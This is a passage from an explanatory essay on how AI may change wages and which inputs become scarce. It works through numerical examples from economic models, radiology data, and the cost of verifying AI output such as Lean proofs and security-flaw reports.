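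V measures what an engineer's work is worth, but competition can keep pay well below that. The calculation also assumes a fixed price for each improvement, though clients may pay less for each one if AI lets every engineer deliver more.

### Why payoff judgement may gain nothing

Workers with good payoff judgement may not benefit more from AI than other workers. They can use a larger share of successful results, and AI makes success easier. But people also put in less effort when they have a better tool, and the two effects can cancel out.

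In a hypothetical case, two engineers each work on one improvement. A success is worth $20,000 to someone who knows how to use it. The first engineer can use 60% of successes, and the second can use 90%. The figures follow from one of the paper's formulas, assuming each engineer chooses the most profitable amount of effort.

| | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
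| First engineer, no AI | 60% | $7,200 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| First engineer, with AI | 60% | $7,200 | $600 | $6,600 |
| Second engineer, no AI | 90% | $16,200 | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| Second engineer, with AI | 90% | $16,200 | $5,100 | $11,100 |

AI saves both engineers $3,000 of effort and doesn't change how often they succeed, so the second engineer's better judgement is still worth $4,500.

The result changes with other formulas. In the paper's medical example, doctors also put in less effort when AI helps with diagnosis, but their diagnoses still become more accurate, so doctors who know how to treat what they find gain the most. If people relaxed so much that they succeeded less often than before, those with the best payoff judgement would gain the least. AI's effect on the value of payoff judgement therefore depends on whether AI raises the quality of the work or just makes the same quality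 easier to reach.

### Why inequality may fall and then rise

A tool that replaces implementation skill most helps people who have little of it. Suppose one lawyer drafts superbly but rarely has a new idea, while another has many ideas but drafts badly. The first has g = 0.5 and the second has g = 0.8, so the first makes one improvement on average and the second makes four.

| | Drafter: M | Drafter: V | Lawyer with ideas: M | Lawyer with ideas: V | Gap |
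|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Early AI | 44 | 44 | 11 | 44 | 0 |
| Better AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 180 |

Early AI narrows the gap because it helps the weaker drafter more. Once AI drafts so well that the lawyers' own drafting skill no longer matters, they differ only in their ideas, and the gap becomes far larger than it was at the start. Agrawal and colleagues find that inequality falls and then rises in this way when implementation skill varies a lot among workers relative to opportunity judgement. If workers differ only in opportunity judgement, inequality rises from the beginning.

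Studies of particular workplaces mostly fit the first stage. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed call-centre staff who received suggested replies from AI. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) reports that the staff solved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled staff solved 34% more, while the most experienced hardly improved. The best staff had stood out because they could predict which reply would work, and AI could do that too.

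A university debating competition gives a hint of the second stage. Roldán-Monés gave randomly chosen debaters an AI tool, which helped weaker debaters to express their arguments more clearly and stronger debaters to refute opponents and sound credible. Agrawal and colleagues see clarity as implementation, and refutation and credibility as closer to judgement, but this is their interpretation of the scores, as the experiment did not measure judgement separately. The narrowing in call centres fits their forecast, but it would look the same if AI later replaced judgement too and the second stage never came.

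### Expert and simple parts of a job

The bicycle model compares people who do the same work, so it leaves out newcomers, who can also change what a job pays. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) start from the fact that a job bundles tasks of different difficulty, and that each worker must be able to do all the tasks that aren't automated. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Automating the expert tasks lets more people qualify, which lowers pay.

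Computers took over routine work in both bookkeeping and warehouse stock-keeping. Bookkeepers no longer had to do simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the problem-solving, while stock clerks lost their most demanding tasks, such as working out prices and tracking inventory, and were left with counting and shelving.

| United States | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
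|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeepers' pay rose 39% while their number fell by about a third. Stock clerks' pay fell 13% while their number nearly tripled. A forecast based only on how much of each job computers could do would have missed the difference.

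In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in task descriptions, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion of a job. They treated words that are rare in ordinary English and specific to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, as signs of expert work. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Wages rose 18% where the expertise required rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much occupations differ.

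The data support the link between expertise and pay better than they support any single explanation of the job losses. The number of bookkeepers may have fallen because fewer people qualified, or because each bookkeeper did so much more that employers needed fewer. Autor and Thompson exclude the second explanation from their model by assumption, though they acknowledge that it is plausible.

The same AI tool can affect senior and junior members of a profession differently. Writing routine code is the simple part of a senior software engineer's job, but it is the expert work that juniors are hired to do. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay, though more people may enter the field. If AI diagnoses illness well and the law lets nurse practitioners take on the work, their pay may rise and doctors' pay may fall.

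People can also keep directing the work while directing it becomes easy. Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), by the three Toronto economists, describes London taxi drivers, who typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. With a phone that finds the route, almost anyone with a car can compete with them. The driver still controls the car, but the job no longer requires scarce knowledge. The partner would be in the same position if AI spotted the risky clauses and recommended what to do about each, and the partner only had to read the recommendations and sign.

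A licence could still protect the partner's fee if few lawyers held one. But in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) expects such rents to be politically unstable.

### The assumption that judgement stays human

The main objection to the judgement models is that they assume only humans can work out payoffs, which many readers think the models show. In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues state that working out payoffs "is not a prediction problem" and put the assumption itself in a footnote. They had a reason at the time, because AI could discover what people want only in simple experiments in closed settings.

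Yet their 2016 article contained an example that points the other way. Engineers had failed to write rules for every situation a driverless car might meet, but they did better once they asked the AI to predict what a human driver would do. The article conceded that some judgement would turn into prediction in the same way. An early commenter asked why a machine that could predict the answer people would agree on to an ethical question could not simply adopt it.

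In the 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues allow machines to exercise judgement but assume it is worse than a person's, because developers must fix it in advance and it cannot adapt to new cases. A slightly lower chance of finding improvements then makes the work much less valuable. Suppose the engineer with g = 0.9 competes with a system that finds improvements 90% as often, so its g is 0.81. With M at 20, the engineer's work is worth 180 and the system's about 85. To match the engineer, the system would need to gain about 42 from each improvement.

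From this they conclude that better tools, paradoxically, make full automation less likely, because the tools raise the value of human judgement. But in their calculation, better tools help only the person and leave the automated system unchanged. In practice a better AI model would usually improve both.

If the assumption fails, the same formula puts people at a disadvantage. A system with g = 0.95 produces 380, more than twice as much as the engineer, because the multiplication magnifies a small advantage in judgement whether a person or a machine has it.

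Other economists doubt that the human advantage will last. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI agents which plan and learn will take over more and more of the judgement that the bicycle model reserves for people, and that the gap in flexibility will keep shrinking. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, writes that AI can already engage in expert judgement. He hopes this will let people with less training make decisions now reserved for doctors and lawyers, which would spread the income from judgement more widely and reduce what the experts earn. The Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also consider a stronger kind of AI in *Genius on Demand* (2025). There, AI creates new knowledge, the best human minds move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, and routine workers may eventually lose all their work.

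Lovén goes further and argues that competent-looking judgement is already abundant. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) objects that a model drafting a peer review only predicts what a competent reviewer would conclude. On this view, AI has made an imitation of judgement cheap, and nobody has yet verified it. The distinction matters a great deal for science but less for pay, because wherever buyers accept the imitation, it holds down the price of real judgement.

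Firm human control keeps some payoff judgement with people, since they decide what the AI should aim for. But one decision can cover a vast number of cases. Once the bank has settled what it costs to insult a customer, the AI can apply that figure to a million payments a day. People are then needed only for payments that the figure does not fit. If that is one payment in 10,000, staff have 100 decisions a day to make, which is work for a handful of people.

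## Find out which input is scarce

Even if AI leaves people only a few decisions, those who make them could earn a great deal, depending on which input is scarcest. An economy with plenty of AI could be short of human time, compute or opportunities, and buyers pay most for whatever is short.

### Workers and solvers

Economists study this with the knowledge hierarchy, a model Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. In the model, people differ in how much they know. A person with knowledge z = 0.6 can solve 60% of the problems that come up, and anyone who knows more can solve those and others. A solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one is worth nothing.

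Workers take on one problem at a time. A worker who fails asks a solver, who knows more. Each question takes some of the solver's time even if the solver doesn't know the answer, because nobody can tell in advance who can solve a problem. Suppose a solver can answer ten questions in the time a worker spends on one problem. Workers with z = 0.6 need help with 40% of their problems, so one solver can support 25 of them. If the workers have z = 0.8, one solver can support 50.

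The hierarchy keeps experts away from routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions". Solvers apply their knowledge to many problems and workers apply theirs to only one, so extra knowledge raises a solver's pay more than a worker's.

### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms that turn compute into AI agents, all with the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can work on problems alone or answer people's questions, while non-autonomous agents can only answer people's questions. The model has more than enough compute to keep every person busy, but more opportunities than people and AI can pursue together. Some autonomous agents therefore work alone, and the rent for an agent equals what it produces working alone.

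In the example that Ide and Talamàs use for their charts, people's knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and a solver can answer two questions in the time a worker spends on one problem. The paper's formulas then give these wages:

| | Person who can solve nothing alone | Person who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Non-autonomous AI that solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
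| Non-autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |

Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people. With AI that solves 85% of problems, the top expert supervises about 13 agents. Together they produce 13.3 units of output. The agents cost 11.3 units, and the expert keeps the remaining 2. Before AI, experts competed for good human workers and had to pay them more than those workers could have produced alone.

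Non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. It produces nothing until someone asks it a question, so spare compute sits idle and is free to use. A beginner can pass every problem to the AI, solve 85% of them and keep the whole 0.85. An autonomous AI could earn 0.425 elsewhere in the time it takes to answer the beginner, so the beginner has to pay that much for help and keeps only the other 0.425.

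Weak autonomous AI leaves beginners worse off than no AI. It competes with them for routine work, and the best solvers switch to supervising AI, so beginners must get help from less knowledgeable people. People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose. If AI solves 85% of problems, someone who also solves 85% earns 0.85 instead of 1.00.

Output is higher with autonomous AI because all the compute is used. A government that restricts autonomy would make beginners better off but shrink the economy. Novices gained the most in the call-centre study, but the AI in that study only suggested replies to staff. Ide and Talamàs warn that such findings may not carry over to AI that does the work alone.

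The experts' gains last only while AI still fails at some problems. With AI that solves 99% of problems, an expert needs 200 agents to have enough questions to answer, and still earns 2. If AI solves every problem, nobody asks the expert anything, so the expert is worth the same as one AI agent and earns 1, less than before AI. Human-level AI comes close to this case for most professionals.

### Three cases

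In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) uses the same model to ask who receives the income when compute is scarce or abundant relative to opportunities. Here z is the share of problems that AI can solve alone.

| | Compute earns | Opportunities earn | People earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | z per AI agent | Nothing | Pay for saving compute or for solving what AI cannot |
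| Compute is abundant, AI is autonomous | Nothing | z each | Pay only if they know more than AI |
| Compute is abundant, every task needs a human act | Nothing | Nothing | All the income, with smaller gaps between people |

The wages for autonomous AI in the previous table belong to the first case, where everyone has work because human work saves compute that is valuable elsewhere.

In the second case, suppose there are 1,000 opportunities and enough compute to run 5,000 AI agents, which solve 80% of the problems they are given. Four out of five agents have nothing to do, so their owners undercut each other until compute is free. Anyone who owns an opportunity can then give it to an agent at no charge and expect, on average, 80% of the value of a solved problem. Nobody will hire a person who knows less than the AI. The AI leaves 200 problems unsolved, which is enough work for 100 experts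 who each handle two. If the AI improves to 95%, only 50 problems are left, enough for 25 experts.

In the third case, each of the 1,000 problems needs a person. If only 300 people are available, 700 problems and most of the compute go unused, so their owners can't charge for them. Each person earns 0.8, but only while people are scarcer than problems. If 1,500 people could do the work, they would compete for the 1,000 problems, and the owners of the problems would again collect most of the income.

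Rents for older Nvidia chips have risen, which suggests that the economy is still in the first case, since compute would not become more expensive if nobody needed it.

### What a new opportunity costs

In the second case, opportunities can stay scarce only if creating more is difficult. Garicano therefore assumes entrepreneurs can create them at a cost C each. He calls C a "packaging cost" because somebody has to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt. They have to specify the task, supply the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for.

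An AI agent that works on one opportunity brings in z on average. Competition leaves no profit, so the price of the opportunity, p, and the rent for the agent, r, must add up to that amount:

p + r = z.

If C is below z, entrepreneurs create opportunities as long as they sell for more than C, which pushes p down to C. If C is above z, no new opportunity can pay for itself. Compute then sits idle, r falls to zero and p equals z. The price of an opportunity is therefore the smaller of the two amounts:

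p = min(C, z), and r = z − p.

With AI that solves 80% of problems, z = 0.8.

| | C = 0.3 | C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| An opportunity earns | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| An AI agent earns | 0.5 | 0 |
| A person who solves 60% alone earns | 0.4 | 0 |

When C is 0.3 and compute is still free, a new opportunity sells for 0.8 and its creator makes 0.5. Others create opportunities too, until all the compute is in use and they have to bid for agents, which raises r to 0.5.

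The person in the last row solves 80% of problems with the AI's help. They take 40% of their problems to the AI, and each answer takes half an agent's time, so the help costs 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. After paying 0.3 for the opportunity, they keep 0.4. When C is 0.9, the help is free but the opportunity costs 0.8, so they keep nothing.

These prices are not all rent. At C = 0.3, a new opportunity earns back only what it cost to create, while someone who already had one for free earns 0.3. At C = 0.9, nobody creates new opportunities, and existing owners keep the full 0.8 as rent.

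According to Garicano, AI would displace people as engines displaced horses only if three conditions held together: AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available opportunities, and new opportunities cost too much to create. Better AI can make the third condition fail. If creating an opportunity costs 0.9 (C) and AI's output from it (z) rises from 0.8 to 0.95, creating opportunities becomes profitable and compute earns 0.05.

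If people specify the tasks and check the results, part of C is their pay. Cheaper packaging then reduces that pay, even as it protects other people's wages by keeping compute scarce.

The result depends on every solved problem being worth 1, no matter how many are solved. In practice, clients order the most valuable contract reviews first. Suppose each new opportunity is worth a little less than the one before. With z = 0.8 and C = 0.3, entrepreneurs stop creating opportunities once a solved problem is worth 0.375, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Any compute still idle at that point stays free. Some opportunities also can't be created at a fixed cost. For example, an entrepreneur can't produce another company for sale with the same customers and contracts.

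Compute therefore stays scarce only if people keep finding valuable new things for AI to do. Trammell argues that inventors always add new things for people to want. That would hurt labour's share of income, but here it would help keep wages above zero.

### Where human experts specialise

Experts in the hierarchy earn money by solving problems that AI cannot. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal and colleagues consider AI that can answer every question, although the best people answer unfamiliar ones better.

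Each question lies at some distance d from what is already known. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, so their answers are worth 1 − d/q and become useless beyond distance q. Experts and AI can work out new answers, which are worth 1 − ηd², where η sets how fast the value falls with distance and is higher for AI than for human experts. For illustration, let q be 0.4, let η be 1 for human experts and 2 for AI, and let the furthest question be at 0.5.

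| Distance | Routine worker | Human expert | AI | Expert's gain over routine worker | Expert's gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before AI, a manager with few experts should send them to questions at distance 0.4, where routine workers can no longer help but experts still do well. With AI, experts add most at distance 0.5, so they move to the most novel questions, but the most they can add to an answer falls from 0.84 to 0.25. The paper does not calculate wages, but in a competitive market experts can't earn more than they add, so their work could become more advanced while their pay falls.

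Agrawal and colleagues write in their summary that routine workers may lose all their work if AI's efficiency approaches that of human experts. In their model, AI displaces routine workers completely under a much weaker condition, which is that its η is at most 1/q², or 6.25 in this example. Even if unfamiliar questions were six times as hard for AI as for a human expert, AI would match or beat routine workers on every question they can usefully answer.

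At first, contracts and habits keep routine workers where they are, and AI takes on questions that experts used to answer or that nobody answered. Employment could therefore be stable in the first years and large losses could still follow. The model assumes unlimited AI at no extra charge. If compute were scarce, routine workers could keep some of the work at lower pay.

### AI with more even abilities

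Current AI is very good at some things and poor at others, and developers are trying to make its abilities more even. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models problems that each have two dimensions, such as the law and the client's business in a contract review. In the model, AI is better than people at one dimension and worse at the other.

When AI improves where it is already strong, labour income rises. When it improves where it is weak, the effect depends on whether people and AI can combine partial answers. For example, a lawyer might combine the AI's reading of a clause with their own knowledge that the customer is about to leave anyway. In other work, partial answers are useless, and only a person or an AI that understands the whole problem can help.

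Suppose people can handle 20% of the legal difficulties and 80% of the business ones, while AI can handle 90% of the legal ones. A solver can again answer two questions in the time it takes to work on one problem. The paper's formulas give the following wages as AI improves on the business side. The last column is for AI that is perfect at both.

| | AI handles 40% of business difficulties | AI handles 60% | AI is perfect at both |
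|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answers can be combined | 1.13 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Only complete answers help | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

If partial answers can be combined, people earn most by supplying what the AI lacks, and their income falls as the AI fills those gaps. If only complete answers help, people rarely have one that the AI needs, so they earn more by asking the AI for help. A more capable AI can help them more often.

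Evidence is needed to tell which row fits a given profession, and existing studies of people working with AI do not distinguish between the two. Both rows end at the same wage, because an AI with no gaps has no missing part for a person to supply. The model also assumes that all people are alike and that opportunities never run out, so the true figure could be lower than 0.58.

### Radiology

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, an AI model released a year later that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Garicano uses radiology to illustrate the third case, in which AI is cheap, every task still needs a person and the income goes to labour.

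Radiologists have done well since. The number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* gives average pay for 2025, but the survey behind it included only about 177 radiologists. A larger survey put the rise at 6.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*.

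AI is common in the profession too. In the United Kingdom, 75% of radiology departments used it in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to pick out features on scans (Royal College of Radiologists, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*). In the United States, about 47% of 215 breast-imaging specialists surveyed had adopted AI for detecting cancer (AuntMinnie, *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*).

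All this fits the third case, but the same figures could have arisen with hardly any help from AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that only one in five British departments say AI has reduced their workload. Demand for complex scans grew 9% in a year while the workforce grew 4.3%, which is enough to explain a shortage. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* adds that departments lack the staff and expertise to introduce and monitor the tools. Only 11% use AI to draft reports, the use that most often saves radiologists work.

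The third case also predicts that pay gaps among radiologists will narrow, but average salaries cannot show whether they have. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. AI that reads scans does not do those parts of the job, so the profession's success so far is weak evidence about AI that could do all of a radiologist's intellectual work.

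Radiologists and the radiologic technologists who operate the scanners are both in short supply. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a region of its size would normally have. Their median pay there is about $142,000. If AI made reading scans almost free, hospitals might want more scans, and technologists could become the bottleneck instead of radiologists.

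### Human control and human time

AI can stay under human control without human time being the bottleneck. People can control AI without acting in each task, and even where every task requires a person to do something, there may be more than enough people to do it.

British radiology has 32% fewer senior doctors than it needs. If AI let each of them do 47% more work, they could meet the whole demand. A radiologist could still read every scan, but radiologists' time would no longer be scarce. Even now, the need for more staff does not always lead to jobs. In 2025, 38% of British radiology departments had a hiring freeze, according to the Royal College of Radiologists.

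You can find the bottleneck by comparing how much output each input would allow. Suppose a city's 20 lawyers each work 150 hours a month, or 3,000 hours in total. Clients want 10,000 contract reviews a month, and there is enough compute for a million.

| The lawyers' part | Reviews they have time for | Reviews done | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour on every review | 3,000 | 3,000 | Lawyers' time |
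| Five minutes on every review | 36,000 | 10,000 | Opportunities |
| Instructions and a small sample | Far more than 36,000 | 10,000 | Opportunities |

The lawyers are in control in every row. In the first row, another lawyer would add 150 reviews a month, and fees rise until clients withdraw 7,000 of their 10,000 requests. In the second row, another lawyer would add no reviews, because the 20 lawyers have 3,000 hours to sell and clients need only 833. Competition therefore pushes the fee down towards what the lawyers could earn elsewhere, and most of the gain goes to the clients, who own the contracts that need reviewing.

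## Estimate the cost of checking AI work

The city's 20 lawyers were scarce when each review took an hour but plentiful when it took five minutes. So how much people can earn from supervising AI depends heavily on how long a check takes. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu apply this idea to the whole economy. They expect verification to become the limit on growth and a source of large rents, because AI keeps making execution cheaper while people can check only a limited amount of work.

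### Two costs for every task

In the paper's model, each task has a cost to automate, which falls as compute grows, and a cost to verify:

cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback delay / checker's experience.

The feedback delay is the time until events reveal whether the work was good. A computer reports some coding errors within milliseconds, but a venture capital investment can take years to succeed or fail. Experience makes checking faster because an expert can often foresee a failure without waiting for it.

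A firm gives a task to AI if AI costs less than a person. It can afford to check the result if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay for a check. These two comparisons divide all work into four zones. In the hypothetical examples below, a person would charge $500 for each task and the verification budget is $100.

| Task | Cost with AI | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
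| Convert a database to a new format | $1 | $10 | Safe industrial: AI does the work and people can check it |
| Write a ten-year company strategy | $5 | $20,000 | Runaway risk: AI does the work and nobody can afford to check it |
| Rewire an old house | $5,000 | $50 | Human artisan: people do the work and others can check it |
| Settle a feud in a family business | $5,000 | $20,000 | Pure tacit: people do the work and nobody can afford to check it |

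As compute gets cheaper, tasks leave the artisan and tacit zones. With human-level AI and enough compute, no intellectual work remains in either zone, and whether work is safe or risky depends only on the cost of checking it.

Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. If these shares are 80% and 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. But unchecked AI work could make up as much as 50% of all tasks, because people may be able to check some tasks that AI doesn't do.

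Firms have a reason to use AI even in the runaway risk zone, because the output looks good immediately, while the harm may appear years later or fall on someone else. The paper's examples include software that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness, and a fund that earns steady returns until a rare event wipes it out.

The feedback delay has a very large effect in this model because the formula counts the whole wait as paid time, on the grounds that the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. But an engineer who spends two days checking a bridge design isn't paid for the bridge's 50-year life, and an insurer can carry the risk instead. If the chance of a $50 million collapse is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5,000, however long the wait. The paper doesn't estimate these costs from data, so its conclusion that most long-term work is too expensive to check depends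 on the formula.

### Who earns the rent from verification

Expert checkers may be expensive even though they are fast. Suppose checking time falls in proportion to experience, while hourly pay rises with experience to the power 1.5. Someone with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for such experts where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, firms would check only a sample of the work, or none of it.

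According to the paper, rents will go to whoever can certify and insure results, because everyone will be able to have AI do the work cheaply. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work will pay extra for a credible guarantee. A company that sells guarantees needs enough capital to pay claims and benefits from reliable records of where AI has failed.

Suppose AI makes an error in 5% of drafts, and each error costs the client $1,000. Most firms can find the errors for $30 a draft, but one firm can use its records to find them for $10. Competition sets the price of guaranteeing a draft at about $30, so the firm with the records earns $20 in rent on each one. If its rivals build equally good records, the price falls to $10 and the rent disappears.

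The $20 goes to the owner of the records. The firm's checkers get a share only if they are hard to replace. According to the paper, the best experts will also cluster in a few firms large enough to insure the work, which would give those firms more power over prices. Verification could therefore be the scarcest input in the economy, while much of the income from it could go to owners of capital and data.

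### Fewer juniors and more training data

Catalini and colleagues see two threats to the supply of human checkers. One, which they call the "missing junior loop", is that AI removes the jobs in which people learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work themselves.

Suppose a profession gains 10 units of experience a year from routine work and loses 10% of its accumulated experience each year as people retire or forget. The stock of experience settles at 100 units. If AI takes over 80% of the routine work, the profession gains only 2 units a year, and the stock falls towards 20. It reaches about 69 after five years and 49 after ten. In the paper's formula, halving experience doubles the cost of a check if wages stay the same.

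Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. Another 3 units a year would hold the stock at 50 in the long run. According to the paper, this has a limit, because if people can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn to do it.

The other threat is the "codifier's curse". When a lawyer corrects a clause in an AI draft, the correction becomes training data for the next model. If the lawyer refuses such work, the developer can pay another lawyer who knows much the same things. Each expert therefore has a reason to take the money, even though experts as a group would earn more if they all refused.

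A shortage of new experts raises the pay of existing ones, while training AI on their corrections lowers it by making them easier to replace. In the example, the profession took ten years to lose half its experience, but AI developers may need much less time to learn from experts' corrections.

### When a check pays for itself

How many checkers firms want to hire depends on what their checks prevent. Checking a piece of AI work pays if

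error rate × loss per error > cost of the check.

Suppose an error costs a firm $1,000, and a check that finds every error costs $30. If AI gets 5% of the work wrong, each unchecked piece costs the firm $50 on average, so checking saves money. At an error rate of 1%, the average loss is only $10, so checking costs more than it saves. The break-even rate is 3%. If the check finds only half of the errors, the break-even rate doubles to 6%, and work with a 5% error rate is no longer worth checking.

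Better AI can reduce the demand for checkers, though demand can rise again if AI gets cheaper and the amount of work increases. Suppose an error costs $1,000 in nine out of ten tasks and $10,000 in the tenth.

| Error rate | Number of tasks | Tasks worth checking | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | All | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | Only those with $10,000 at stake | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | Only those with $10,000 at stake | 1,000 |
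| 0.1% | 10,000 | None | 0 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the amount of work has to grow tenfold to keep the same number of checkers busy. If it falls to 0.1%, checkers gain nothing from more work of the same kind and would need tasks in which an error costs more than $30,000.

Firms consider only the losses they bear. If customers bear 60% of each $1,000 loss, an error costs the firm $400, and it will skip the $30 check even at an error rate of 5%. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check too little, and they favour strict liability or compulsory insurance. In the example, making the firm pay the full $1,000 would make every check worthwhile. Such rules would also create work for checkers.

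A more reliable AI model can save a firm the cost of checking. Suppose one model gets 4% of the $1,000 tasks wrong and another gets 0.8% wrong. Errors would cost an average of $40 a task with the first model and $8 with the second. Since checking costs $30 a task, the firm would check only the first model's work. It would therefore pay up to $22 more per task for the second model, whose developer could collect money that would otherwise go to checkers.

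### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a check can take almost no human time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

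Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right theorem, but they don't have to follow the argument. Catalini and colleagues count proofs as "easy verification" because people can check the answer without knowing how the AI found it.

People could not keep up with AI work if they had to read every line themselves. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line a second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish it.

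Understanding a proof is still expensive. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on one of the problems, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI's help. A buyer needs expert readers to get an explanation, though not to know that a result is true.

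A computer running Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but most professional work has no equivalent test, including the work of judging whether a merger is a good idea.

### Flaws in software

Software security work lies somewhere between proofs and company strategy in how hard it is to check. An expert can often confirm a flaw by reproducing it, but this takes time. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws with AI. In May, *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress in software security, which had depended mainly on finding flaws, now depended on how fast people could verify, report and repair them.

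For each flaw, a reviewer reproduces the problem, reassesses how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The software's maintainers then have to design a repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. In October Anthropic was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

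By 2 November, AI had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those, according to the programme's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

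These counts don't isolate the cost of checking, because maintainers also need time to write and release fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's count, maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, 217 of which were listed as "fixed" in the public ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

The dashboard's history suggests that capacity can grow. On 22 May it listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repaired ones, according to a post on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. By November, reports had tripled to 5,087 and repairs had grown more than sixfold. These figures overstate the growth in capacity, because some repairs came later only because maintainers need time after each report.

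Software maintainers do much of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He examined 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic's scanning service for shifting validation to maintainers.

Open-source maintainers are usually volunteers, so their time can be the bottleneck without earning them anything. Scarcity raises pay only if someone has to pay for what is scarce. Companies that repair their own code have staff to do the work and benefit directly from it. Users of a security tool that Anthropic released for these companies patched over 2,100 flaws with it in the first three weeks.

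### AI that checks AI

Firms can also use AI to check the work, which gets cheaper as the price of compute falls. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence. An AI checker trained on the same data as the AI it checks may share its blind spots and make correlated errors.

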